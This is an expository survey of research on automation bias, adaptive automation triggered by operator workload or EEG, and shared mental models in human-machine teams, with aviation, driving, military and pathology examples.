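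Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which an operator fails to act because the aid gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which an operator follows the aid's advice although better evidence contradicts it. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 professional pilots for both in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998). During simulated flights, the automation sometimes failed without warning, for example by not changing altitude as instructed. The pilots missed about 55% of these failures. A message then reported an engine fire that the other instruments did not confirm, and every pilot who responded to it shut the engine down. About two-thirds later remembered seeing at least one confirming sign that the simulator had never shown.

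That experiment had no group flying without the automation, so pilots might have missed some of the events even without it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) added such a group, using 80 students and a simpler simulated flight. Students with an aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students without one noticed 97% of the same events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, even though gauges they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it. The students had nothing at stake, which probably increased their errors, but the expert pilots in the previous year's experiment also did badly.

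### An explanation based on attention

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. An operator with several jobs has to choose where to look. If an aid is reliable, looking elsewhere usually does no harm, and each uneventful hour strengthens the habit. Eventually the aid fails while the operator is busy with something else. The operator may also look at the display that contradicts the aid without taking it in, so requiring operators to open the right screen doesn't guarantee that they will check the aid.

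This account fits the 1993 results. People who only had to monitor had no other task to draw their attention away, and changes in reliability gave the others a reason to keep looking. The account also fits the pilots' errors, since experts have had the most practice with aids that work. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that practice does not eliminate complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that this bias affects teams as well as individuals.

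Lapses in attention explain errors of omission better than errors of commission. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick traced omissions to lapses in vigilance, but traced commissions partly to participants' belief that the aid's judgement was better than their own. An operator with that belief can study all the evidence and still defer to the aid.

### Ignoring good advice

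Operators can also rely too little on automation. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators would switch the process to manual at night unless managers were present. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft and shot down an Iranian airliner with nearly 300 people on board. The ship's AEGIS air-defence system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and identified it as civilian, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

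Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, set out to measure both errors in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered an answer, and participants could change their own. On the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%.

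A logistic regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI gave a coefficient of −0.937 for being a cadet. This is an odds ratio of about 0.39 (*e*^−0.937), so a cadet's odds of following wrong advice were about two-fifths of a similar civilian's. The 3.9% and 9.0% figures appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the model's estimated probabilities of following it were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

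The researchers also counted both groups as rejecting correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this probably overstates the problem, because they counted anyone who did not switch answers as rejecting the advice. The advice was right in about half the rounds, and cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they should have disagreed with correct advice in only about 12% of rounds (0.5 × 0.23). Most of these rejections probably came from people who already had the right answer. The finding on wrong advice is more reliable, although the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and both AI and people's experience of it had changed by then.

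*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly how the two errors trade off. The researchers asked 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Overall, they were more accurate than participants who liked AI.

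That advantage depends on how often the machine is wrong. In this experiment, four of the seven scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 15% of right ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% and rejects 10%. At the experiment's error rate, the sceptic handles 76% of suggestions correctly and the enthusiast 73%. If only one suggestion in 20 is wrong, the sceptic handles 84% correctly and the enthusiast about 89%. Hiring sceptics to check an AI is therefore good advice only if the AI is wrong fairly often.

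### Why the rates differ

Professionals show automation bias even in their own field. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common form of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate, which the researchers describe as automation bias in its purest form.

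The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average. But at the 25% threshold, it changed 38 answers from right to wrong and only 29 from wrong to right. Some of the 38 may reflect ordinary variation between two sittings, since nobody repeated the task without the AI.

Most experts did not simply adopt the AI's figure. They moved part of the way toward it, which psychologists call anchoring. The researchers modelled this as a weighted average:

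*F* = (1 − *w*)*I* + *wA*

Here *I* is the expert's first estimate, *A* is the AI's advice, *F* is the final estimate and *w* is the weight on the advice. The regression gave a weight of 0.44 to the AI's advice and 0.55 to the expert's own estimate, without forcing the two to add up to one. An expert who first said 20% and then saw 40% would end up near 29%, on the other side of the line, while feeling that the final judgement was mostly their own. A ten-second limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. Harmful reversals occurred at a rate of 19 in 280 with or without the limit, but their average error grew from 19 to 28 percentage points under it.

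Seven per cent sounds reassuring beside the 65% that Skitka and colleagues found among students, but the studies count different things:

| People and task | Error | Counted out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, simulated flight | Followed a wrong recommendation | Wrong recommendations | 65% |
| Online participants, emissions figures | Accepted a figure that broke a definition | Errors of that type | 69% |
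| Online participants, emissions figures | Accepted a figure with a wrong digit | Errors of that type | 18% |
| Young public, aircraft | Switched to a wrong answer | Rounds with wrong advice | 18% |
| West Point cadets, aircraft | Switched to a wrong answer | Rounds with wrong advice | 8% |
| Pathology experts, tumour cells | Gave up a right answer for a wrong one | All assisted estimates | 7% |

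The estimates used to calculate the pathologists' rate include some for which the AI was right and some that the pathologist had already got wrong. The rate would have been higher if the researchers had counted only cases in which the pathologist was right at first and the AI's advice was wrong.

The difficulty of checking matters at least as much. Beck and colleagues found that the same people, checking the same kind of table, caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as an emission. Only 21% recognised that one suggestion was correct, which required knowing two methods of accounting for purchased electricity. More vigilance would not have helped people who could not tell whether an answer was correct.

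Expertise and realistic tasks probably also lower the rate. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. All four that found no bias had experts doing work from their own field, and three studies with the same setup did find bias, but much less of it. Because the experts also had the realistic tasks, the two effects cannot be separated. Workload may also matter. The pilots of 1998 were experts doing familiar work and still missed over half the failures, but they were flying an aircraft at the same time, whereas the pathologists had one image to look at.

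None of these aids adjusted itself to what people accepted, as a machine optimised against human judgement could.

### On the road and in combat

Kahn and colleagues use Tesla's Autopilot as an example of drivers relying too much on automation. The system steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. In the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. US road-safety regulators later examined nearly a thousand crashes. They found that foreseeable misuse by the driver had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not keep drivers sufficiently engaged.

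In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later regulators opened an investigation into whether the update had worked. In August 2025 a Miami jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot was reaching for a dropped phone.

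Crash reports show that drivers stop supervising the automation, with fatal results, but they don't show how often. Drivers of ordinary cars also reach for phones, so to measure the effect of the automation, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile with and without it, for similar drivers on similar roads.

The US Army's Patriot missile system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003. In two of them, it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics faulted the training for favouring rote drills over judgement. Yet in some incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Requiring human approval added little protection because the operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system.

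The Army's own choices may be more to blame than its operators' psychology. As Kahn and colleagues point out in their study of the cadets, when procedures call for more trust in a machine than its accuracy warrants, the mistake is the organisation's. CSET's comparison supports this reading. The Navy ran AEGIS, a very similar system, with more people checking each target and training that stressed how equipment could fail. The Vincennes crew still shot down an airliner in 1988, but their error was to disbelieve a correct display.

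During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a *Newsweek* article from November 2026, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir, whose Maven system the US military used for targeting, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so the strike cannot yet count as evidence of automation bias.

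### Training, accountability and cognitive forcing

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Designers of adaptive automation later took up the first idea. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators need to learn general strategies for diagnosis as well as fixed responses. This training is expensive, and it costs the most for the most successful systems, where it seems least necessary, because their operators get the least practice on the job. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's argument, saying that training, procedures and design can also worsen the problems they are meant to solve.

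Experiencing an aid's failures seems to help operators more than being warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience the aid's failures during training, and these participants later checked it more thoroughly, though still not thoroughly enough. Doing this during real work would be risky. Bainbridge warned that if designers deliberately make a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, the operators will stop trusting it. The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not vary the cadets' training, so they cannot tell whether West Point taught the cadets to resist bad advice or selected people who already did.

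Evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which made no significant difference, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Skitka and colleagues reduced automation bias among students by making them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability can make people check more carefully, but it cannot help them recognise an error they do not understand. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants and saw no improvement, though the bonus was only 75 pence, which made it a weak test of financial incentives.

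Designers can also change what the machine shows. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which an AI withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses something that is there. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, which would replace errors of commission with errors of omission.

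Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can rely on a machine's advice, typically by having them decide before they see it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation at once. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. The cadets and the public also answered before seeing advice, which may have lowered their error rates, but no group saw the advice first, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

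Deciding first takes time. If it adds 15 seconds for each of the 100 shapes the drone marks on the moor, the operator spends an extra 25 minutes while the walker waits. A person who has committed to an answer may also defend it against good advice. Bainbridge cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. A pathologist usually has time for that extra work, because a tissue sample will look the same a minute later, but a pilot with an engine-fire warning may not.

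## Automation that adapts to the operator's state, from the 1990s

Cognitive forcing requires the same extra effort whether the operator is idle or overwhelmed. Adaptive automation takes on more or less of the work in response to events, the operator's performance or the operator's state, while static automation always does the same share. If the operator makes the change, researchers call the automation adaptable.

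William Rouse described this idea in 1988 as "adaptive aiding". According to *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control*, the machine should help only when the operator's performance is at risk. That same year Earl Wiener, who had surveyed Boeing 757 pilots, complained of "clumsy" automation that adds work when operators are already busy. For example, if air traffic control changes the runway late in a descent, the pilots have to reprogram the flight management system in the last minutes before landing.

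Adaptive automation can also return tasks to the operator. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people steer and manage fuel in a simulated flight while an automated routine handled the engine task. Participants caught few of the routine's failures over the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had monitored poorly took it over, and control groups never did. Once the routine was running again, the first two groups caught significantly more of its failures.

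This supports Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control the process by hand for part of each shift. It also suggests that measuring the operator's state may be unnecessary, since a scheduled period of manual control improved monitoring too.

### The control loop

Most adaptive systems measure the operator and use the result in a feedback loop. *Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) compares this loop to a thermostat. The system estimates the operator's workload from the measurements and compares the estimate with a threshold. It then moves work to or from the machine and tells the operator about the change.

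Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, built a loop of this kind for air traffic controllers. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity, a measurement known as an electroencephalogram (EEG). Every eighth of a second, software took the latest two seconds of signal, removed the effect of blinks and discarded stretches that movement had spoiled. It then measured the power in two frequency bands: theta at the front of the head, which tends to rise with mental effort, and alpha further back, which tends to fall. A weighted sum turned these measurements into a score:

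*y*(*t*) = Σ *wᵢfᵢ*(*t*) + *b*

Each *fᵢ* is the power at one electrode and frequency, *wᵢ* is its weight and *b* is a constant. The software had estimated each controller's weights from two three-minute samples of traffic, one easy and one hard. The workload index was the average score over 30 seconds.

When the index rose above a controller's personal threshold, the radar screen hid aircraft that had no bearing on the controller's sector, showed only critical alerts and highlighted whichever aircraft was calling on the radio. The controller still made every decision, so the loop automated only some of the information filtering.

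Automation that takes over a whole task needs to give the operator more information. *Adaptive automation* (Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter, 2018) describes a driving simulator with a coloured bar on the dashboard. The bar was green while the car steered itself, yellow shortly before the car returned the steering to the driver, and red while the driver steered.

### Stopping tasks from switching back and forth

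A loop with a single threshold can behave badly when the estimate hovers near it. Suppose software rates the search operator's workload from 0 to 100 every ten seconds and takes over the drone's camera whenever the rating is above 70. The table shows who has the camera under that rule, and under a rule with separate thresholds for taking it and giving it back:

| Seconds | Rating | One threshold, at 70 | On above 70, off below 60 |
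|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66 | Operator | Operator |
| 10 | 71 | Machine | Machine |
| 20 | 69 | Operator | Machine |
| 30 | 72 | Machine | Machine |
| 40 | 68 | Operator | Machine |
| 50 | 71 | Machine | Machine |
| 60 | 67 | Operator | Machine |
| 70 | 63 | Operator | Machine |
| 80 | 58 | Operator | Operator |

With one threshold, control of the camera switches between the operator and the automation six times in a minute, although the operator's workload barely changes. Using two separate thresholds, which engineers call hysteresis, reduces this to two switches.

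Switching can happen even without noise in the ratings, because the machine's help lowers them. Suppose the operator's workload is a steady 75 without help and the help takes off 10 points. With a single threshold at 70, the machine takes the camera and the rating falls to 65, so the machine gives the camera back. The rating returns to 75 and the cycle starts again. If *u* is the workload without help and *a* is the effect of the help, the cycle occurs when

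*T*(on) < *u* < *T*(off) + *a*

No value of *u* meets this condition if the gap between the thresholds is at least *a*. Here the off threshold has to be 60 or lower, with the extra margin for noise lowering it further. But with a wider gap, the machine keeps the task longer after the operator could have taken it back. If the gap is wide enough, the machine never gives the task back, and the automation is static again.

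In one version of their system, Cabrall and colleagues used separate time limits: the car took over the steering after the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and gave it back after the driver had watched the road for 4.5 seconds in total. Aricò and colleagues used one threshold and relied on the 30-second average to limit switching. But averaging causes delay. If workload jumps from calm to busy and the threshold is halfway between, a 30-second average takes 15 seconds to reach it.

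### What should trigger a change

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe four basic triggers, which designers can combine:

| Trigger | Example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | An aircraft's defences switch on at a set point in an attack | Fits existing procedures | Designers must foresee the event, and the trigger ignores how the operator is coping |
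| Performance | Help starts when the operator misses too many changes on a map | Responds to the individual | Can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to register a problem |
| Model of the operator | Manual control returns when the model predicts poor monitoring | Needs no measurements during the task | A simple model treats all operators alike |
| Physiology | Help starts when an EEG index rises | Measures continuously, even when the operator does nothing visible | Needs sensors, whose signals can be hard to interpret |

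The most ambitious work has used physiological triggers. In the 1990s Alan Pope and his colleagues developed an EEG index of engagement. *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, gives the formula as 20 × beta/(alpha + theta), where each term is the power in one frequency band. For example, if beta makes up 15% of the signal's power, alpha 20% and theta 30%, the index is 6. An adaptive system can keep engagement moderate by switching a task between the operator and the machine in response to changes in the index.

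It is less clear what such signals measure. Dehais, Lafont and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* that mental workload is easy to quantify but hard to define, and that different measures of it often disagree. In the search on the moor, the operator's pulse might rise because they have too many tasks, or because a red patch on the screen might be the walker's jacket. In the second case, the machine would take the camera away just when the operator most needed it.

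A model that predicts workload from recent events might make sensors unnecessary. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, asked people to keep three, five or seven simulated drones fuelled. A buzzer went off every few seconds, and participants pressed a pedal as soon as they felt it. Slow or missing responses indicated high workload. Workload changed within seconds, which a 30-second average would partly hide. Recent events alone predicted workload weakly, but measures of how well the operator was keeping track of the fuel levels predicted it much better. Operators no longer need the buzzer once such a model is trained, but the model works only for the task it was trained on, so each new task would need its own.

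### Whether timing matters

To show that adapting automation to the operator's state matters, researchers have to compare it with the same help given at other times, because any help may be useful to a busy operator. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe such a comparison, which Brian Hilburn and his colleagues made in 1997 with military air traffic controllers. A tool that advised on descent paths reduced workload more when it came on in heavy traffic than when it was always on or came on only in light traffic. The researchers judged workload from the controllers' pupils and heartbeats.

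A later experiment seems to show an even clearer benefit, but its design undermines the comparison. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) had 16 people supervise an aerial drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. Static automation turned on target-recognition software halfway through every mission. Adaptive automation turned it on at the same point, but only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on a map. In the second half, people noticed 22.6% of changes without automation, 42.9% with static automation and 57.8% with adaptive automation. Their average workload ratings were 42.5, 32.5 and 23.8, respectively.

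In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, participants fell below the threshold and received exactly the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. The software stayed off in the other four. Even if accuracy in those four had risen from 0 to 100%, the average would have risen by only 6.25 points (4/64 × 100). The gap was 14.9 points, so most of it must have another cause, such as chance or what participants expected.

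De Visser and Parasuraman (2011), in *Adaptive Aiding of Human–Robot Teaming*, followed this with two experiments in a more realistic simulation. In the first, people working with imperfect target-recognition software did better than either the people or the software alone. In the second, the software turned on depending on the task load, and participants reported lower workload, more trust and more self-confidence than with static automation or none. These benefits matter to operators, but they do not show that the team identified more targets.

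Aricò and colleagues tested their EEG loop with 12 student controllers finishing a three-year course in Toulouse. Each handled two 15-minute scenarios that went from easy to hard, one with the loop and one without. The loop changed the screen more often in the hard period (*p* = 0.04), and the students responded faster with it (*p* = 0.045). Their EEG index in the hard period was also lower with the loop (*p* = 0.04), but the drop in their own workload ratings was not significant (*p* = 0.068). The sample was small, and the significant results were only just below the 0.05 threshold. The study also didn't test keeping the simpler screen on throughout, which might have helped the students just as much as the loop did.

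Bailey and colleagues used a better control. In their first experiment, 40 students did a set of flight-related tasks while a steering task switched between manual and automatic. For half of them, their own EEG controlled the switching. Each of the others received the schedule of switches that someone else's EEG had produced. Matching the switches to a person's own brain activity made no measurable difference to performance, but it did improve situation awareness among students whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency.

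The driving experiment by Cabrall and colleagues shows most clearly how timing can matter. On a simulated road, 31 drivers changed a CD six times during each drive. In the "backup" version, they steered until they looked away, when the car took over. In the "forced" version, the car steered until they looked away, when it handed the steering to them. The median results were:

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
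|---|---|---|---|
| Time the car steered itself | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

The forced version had the best average because the car did most of the steering, but its largest errors were much worse than the backup version's. The forced version gave work back to people who were busy with something else, whereas the 1996 experiment gave it back for ten minutes, either at a planned time or after poor monitoring. Of the 31 drivers, 22 preferred the backup version and only one preferred the forced version.

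Drivers with the backup also looked away from the road more. The automation never failed and the road had no other traffic, so looking away had no consequences. On a real road, a system that backs up distracted drivers could encourage distraction.

### The 2025 meta-analysis

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies published since 2000. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means that people did better with adaptive automation, so for workload it means a lower workload. If scores follow a bell curve, *g* also gives the share of people without adaptive automation whom the average person with it would outdo:

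| Outcome | *g* | 95% interval | Share outdone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety proxies | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |

These figures need cautious reading. Johnson's short conference paper gives rounded values, and all three intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the estimate. That would be a surprising coincidence, since the outcomes differ and not every study measured all of them. The reference list has only 22 entries, several of them theoretical, so readers cannot identify the 35 studies behind the averages or check the calculations.

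The comparison group is a bigger problem because it mixes static automation with manual control, so part of each benefit may come from having automation at all. Johnson also included systems in which the operator makes the changes, so the averages cannot show whether it is better for the machine to make them.

Accident rates were seldom available, so the safety figure is based on proxies such as noticing a critical event or recovering after the automation fails. No study measured whether operators kept their skills over the long term. Two tested manual performance soon afterwards, and one found no difference while the other found a slight decline. The evidence that adaptive automation makes work feel easier is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it prevents accidents or preserves skill.

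### Who should make the change

Billings and Woods objected in 1994 that operators may be unable to predict what an adaptive system will do. Adaptable automation reduces this problem because operators make the changes themselves. But deciding when to hand over a task adds to their work when they have the least attention to spare.

Bailey and colleagues found some evidence of that drawback. In a second experiment, participants pressed a button to automate the steering task. They reported more workload and managed fuel worse than people who received the same pattern of automation without choosing it. They also reported more workload than participants in the first experiment, whose steering was automated based on their EEG, though the two groups performed about equally well. However, the design put adaptable automation at a disadvantage, because participants had to press the button again for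 every ten seconds of automatic steering.

Operators may also choose the wrong level of automation. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people looking and listening for targets did better when researchers assigned the level of automation than when they chose it themselves. Earlier studies that Bailey and colleagues cite found that operators strongly prefer to keep manual control even when they could automate a task. But Johnson describes experiments by Jürgen Sauer and his colleagues in which adaptable automation supported more active strategies and greater self-confidence under high stress. Automation that turned on after poor performance sometimes made people more tired and anxious, perhaps because they felt corrected.

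Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo suggest compromises that leave the decision with the operator. The machine can request permission to take over a task (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects (level 6). The second option requires less of a busy operator, but silence could mean either that the operator consents or that they missed the announcement. Parasuraman and colleagues would let the machine act without permission in emergencies that threaten the crew.

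Operators can also set the conditions for automation in advance. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, which had passed simulator and flight tests by 1999, let helicopter crews do this before a mission. It then adapted to the mission without requiring the crew to make every decision in flight.

### Surprise, transparency and override

Adaptation adds another trigger for changes in what a machine does, and so another way to cause mode confusion. When an autopilot changes mode at a set altitude, the pilot can see the altitude on an instrument, but an operator cannot feel or check an EEG index that triggers a change. In the driving simulator, the steering wheel did not turn while the car steered itself, so the simulated wheels jumped to the steering wheel's angle when control returned to the driver. This jump may have contributed to the largest errors in the forced version.

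Johnson recommends that machines show who is doing what and why, and let operators override them quickly. A short message such as "assisting because workload is high" can keep an operator from mistaking a deliberate change for a fault. An override helps only if the operator uses it in time, as the Nagoya crash showed.

A trial with 24 US Army aviators complicates the advice about transparency. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) had them perform four sessions of simulated flight tasks while a model of their workload determined when to offer automation. The display either explained the automation's state and reasons or left them out, and the change in automation was either voluntary or forced.

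The explanations increased workload, and the aviators understood and predicted the situation better without them. Explanations alone did not significantly increase trust, but voluntary changes did. Voluntary changes also helped the aviators keep track of events as control passed between them and the machine. The best combination was a voluntary change without an explanation, and the worst was a forced change with one.

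An explanation takes attention every time it appears, but it helps mainly when the operator would otherwise misunderstand the change. An aviator who has just agreed to a change already knows it is happening. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend omitting explanations by default and offering them on demand or in selected phases of a flight. That seems sensible for routine changes, but an operator who does not realise the machine has made a mistake is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

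Cars already on sale adapt to their drivers, often in the way that Cabrall and colleagues found worst. They looked at 2017 models that could steer and control speed under supervision, and found that carmakers commonly dealt with inattentive drivers by handing control back to them. The threat of losing the automation may persuade drivers to watch the road, but a car that carries it out immediately gives the steering to someone who is looking elsewhere. A suspension like the one in Tesla's 2023 update can deter inattention without that danger if the car keeps steering until the driver is watching the road.

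## Shared mental models between people and machines, from the 2000s

Most adaptive systems responded to how busy the operator seemed, not to what the operator knew or expected. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, note that designers usually studied operators beforehand, then built the findings into a fixed algorithm. A rule that takes control of the drone's camera when workload passes 70 will do so whether or not the operator expects it. Psychologists already had a theory about what teammates need to expect of each other, but they had developed it for human crews.

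### A theory built for crews

In 1993 Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse proposed that a crew coordinates well when its members' mental models overlap, because each member can then predict what the others will need and do. They suggested that each person holds as many as four models:

| Model | What it covers | Example from a search team |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | How the technical systems work | A cold battery drains faster |
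| Task | Procedures, possible outcomes and how to handle them | Search the stream beds first after rain |
| Team interaction | Roles, and who tells whom what | The ground crew reports to the truck every ten minutes |
| Teammates | Their skills, habits and beliefs | The pilot goes quiet when concentrating |

Later researchers often reduce the four to two, one for the task and one for the team.

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested whether teammates with similar mental models perform better, using 56 pairs of undergraduates flying missions in a combat simulation. Each student separately rated how closely concepts were related to one another, and an algorithm turned the ratings into a network. Pairs with more similar networks later worked together and performed better, both for models of the task and for models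 of the team. How well the pairs worked together accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance, as the theory predicts. Performance came after the ratings, so it can't have produced the similarity, but something else, such as general ability, might explain both.

Lim and Klein (2006) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Among 71 military combat teams, those whose members had more similar mental models of the task or of teamwork tended to perform better.

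### Agreeing and being wrong

Teammates can also share a mistake. Suppose the operator and the drone's software each have an answer to five questions before the search on the moor:

| Question | Operator | Software | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the flight home from the far slope? | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes in today's wind |
| How much charge does the drone hold in reserve? | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
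| Which sector is the ground crew searching? | B | B | A |
| Who confirms a sighting? | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| What does it mean when the drone hovers? | Possible sighting | Lost signal | Lost signal |

Four of the five answers match, so similarity is 80%. The operator is right twice and the software three times, so their average accuracy is 50%. The answer in the first row could lead to the loss of the aircraft, because a drone that turns back with nine minutes of charge will come down a minute short of the truck. As with the overflowing tank, measuring disagreement would not reveal the problem.

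Similarity is enough when a team only needs a convention, such as which side to pass on in a corridor, but accuracy matters when the answer depends on facts, such as flight times. Researchers disagree about whether accuracy belongs in the definition of a shared mental model. Catholijn Jonker and her colleagues define it by agreement alone, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) limited their meta-analysis to studies that compared teammates with each other. But accuracy also predicted performance in Lim and Klein's combat teams, and researchers who measured only similarity would count the drone's last flight as a success.

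Simple percentages also do not account for specialisation, since a drone pilot does not need to know how to splint a leg. In 2000, Nancy Cooke, a psychologist who studies team cognition, therefore proposed additional scores for what members know about their own roles, what they know about each other's, and whether at least one person knows each important fact. In her studies, teams often became less specialised over time, and performance rose as members learned more about each other's jobs.

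The question about the ground crew's sector tests situation awareness, because the answer will change within the hour. Researchers often use such questions as a stand-in for measuring mental models. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes shared situation awareness as much easier to measure objectively than shared mental models. Researchers can pause a simulation, ask everyone what is happening and compare the answers with the simulator's record. But someone with an excellent mental model can still answer incorrectly because a radio broke or they were looking elsewhere.

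### What a machine would need

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues (2004) asked what it would take for a machine to join a team with people, in *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*. Human teamwork, they wrote, is founded on a "Basic Compact", an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. People must also be able to predict and redirect one another, and to maintain common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they share.

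People have to work at common ground even when they have good equipment. During an army exercise that researchers watched, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had noticed it, because the display could not show who had looked.

To meet the ten challenges, a machine must enter into a compact, model its partners' intentions, be predictable, accept direction, reveal its status and plans, interpret people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help direct attention and limit the effort that coordination takes. Some of these requirements conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then be less willing to adapt to it. Reporting everything also uses up the operator's attention, which the machine is supposed to protect.

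Alarms illustrate the second difficulty. An autopilot that compensates for ice on one wing can mask the problem, much as the China Airlines 747's autopilot masked a failed engine. An alarm with a fixed threshold usually goes off too early, and becomes a nuisance, or too late to help. A good human copilot would mention that the aircraft was taking more and more effort to hold level. To do the same, a machine would have to judge when its own effort was unusual enough to mention.

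### Coactive design

Engineers found it hard to build systems from lists of teamwork virtues. In *Coactive Design* (2014), Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues proposed a method for turning these virtues into requirements for software and displays. The three main requirements are that teammates can see the relevant parts of each other's status and knowledge (observability), anticipate each other's actions well enough to rely on them (predictability), and influence what the others do (directability).

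The method starts from capacity, which is everything an activity requires, such as knowledge, skill, energy and time. A machine that lacks some of this capacity has a "hard" dependency and can't do the job without help. A "soft" dependency is an opportunity to do better by working together on a job the machine could do alone.

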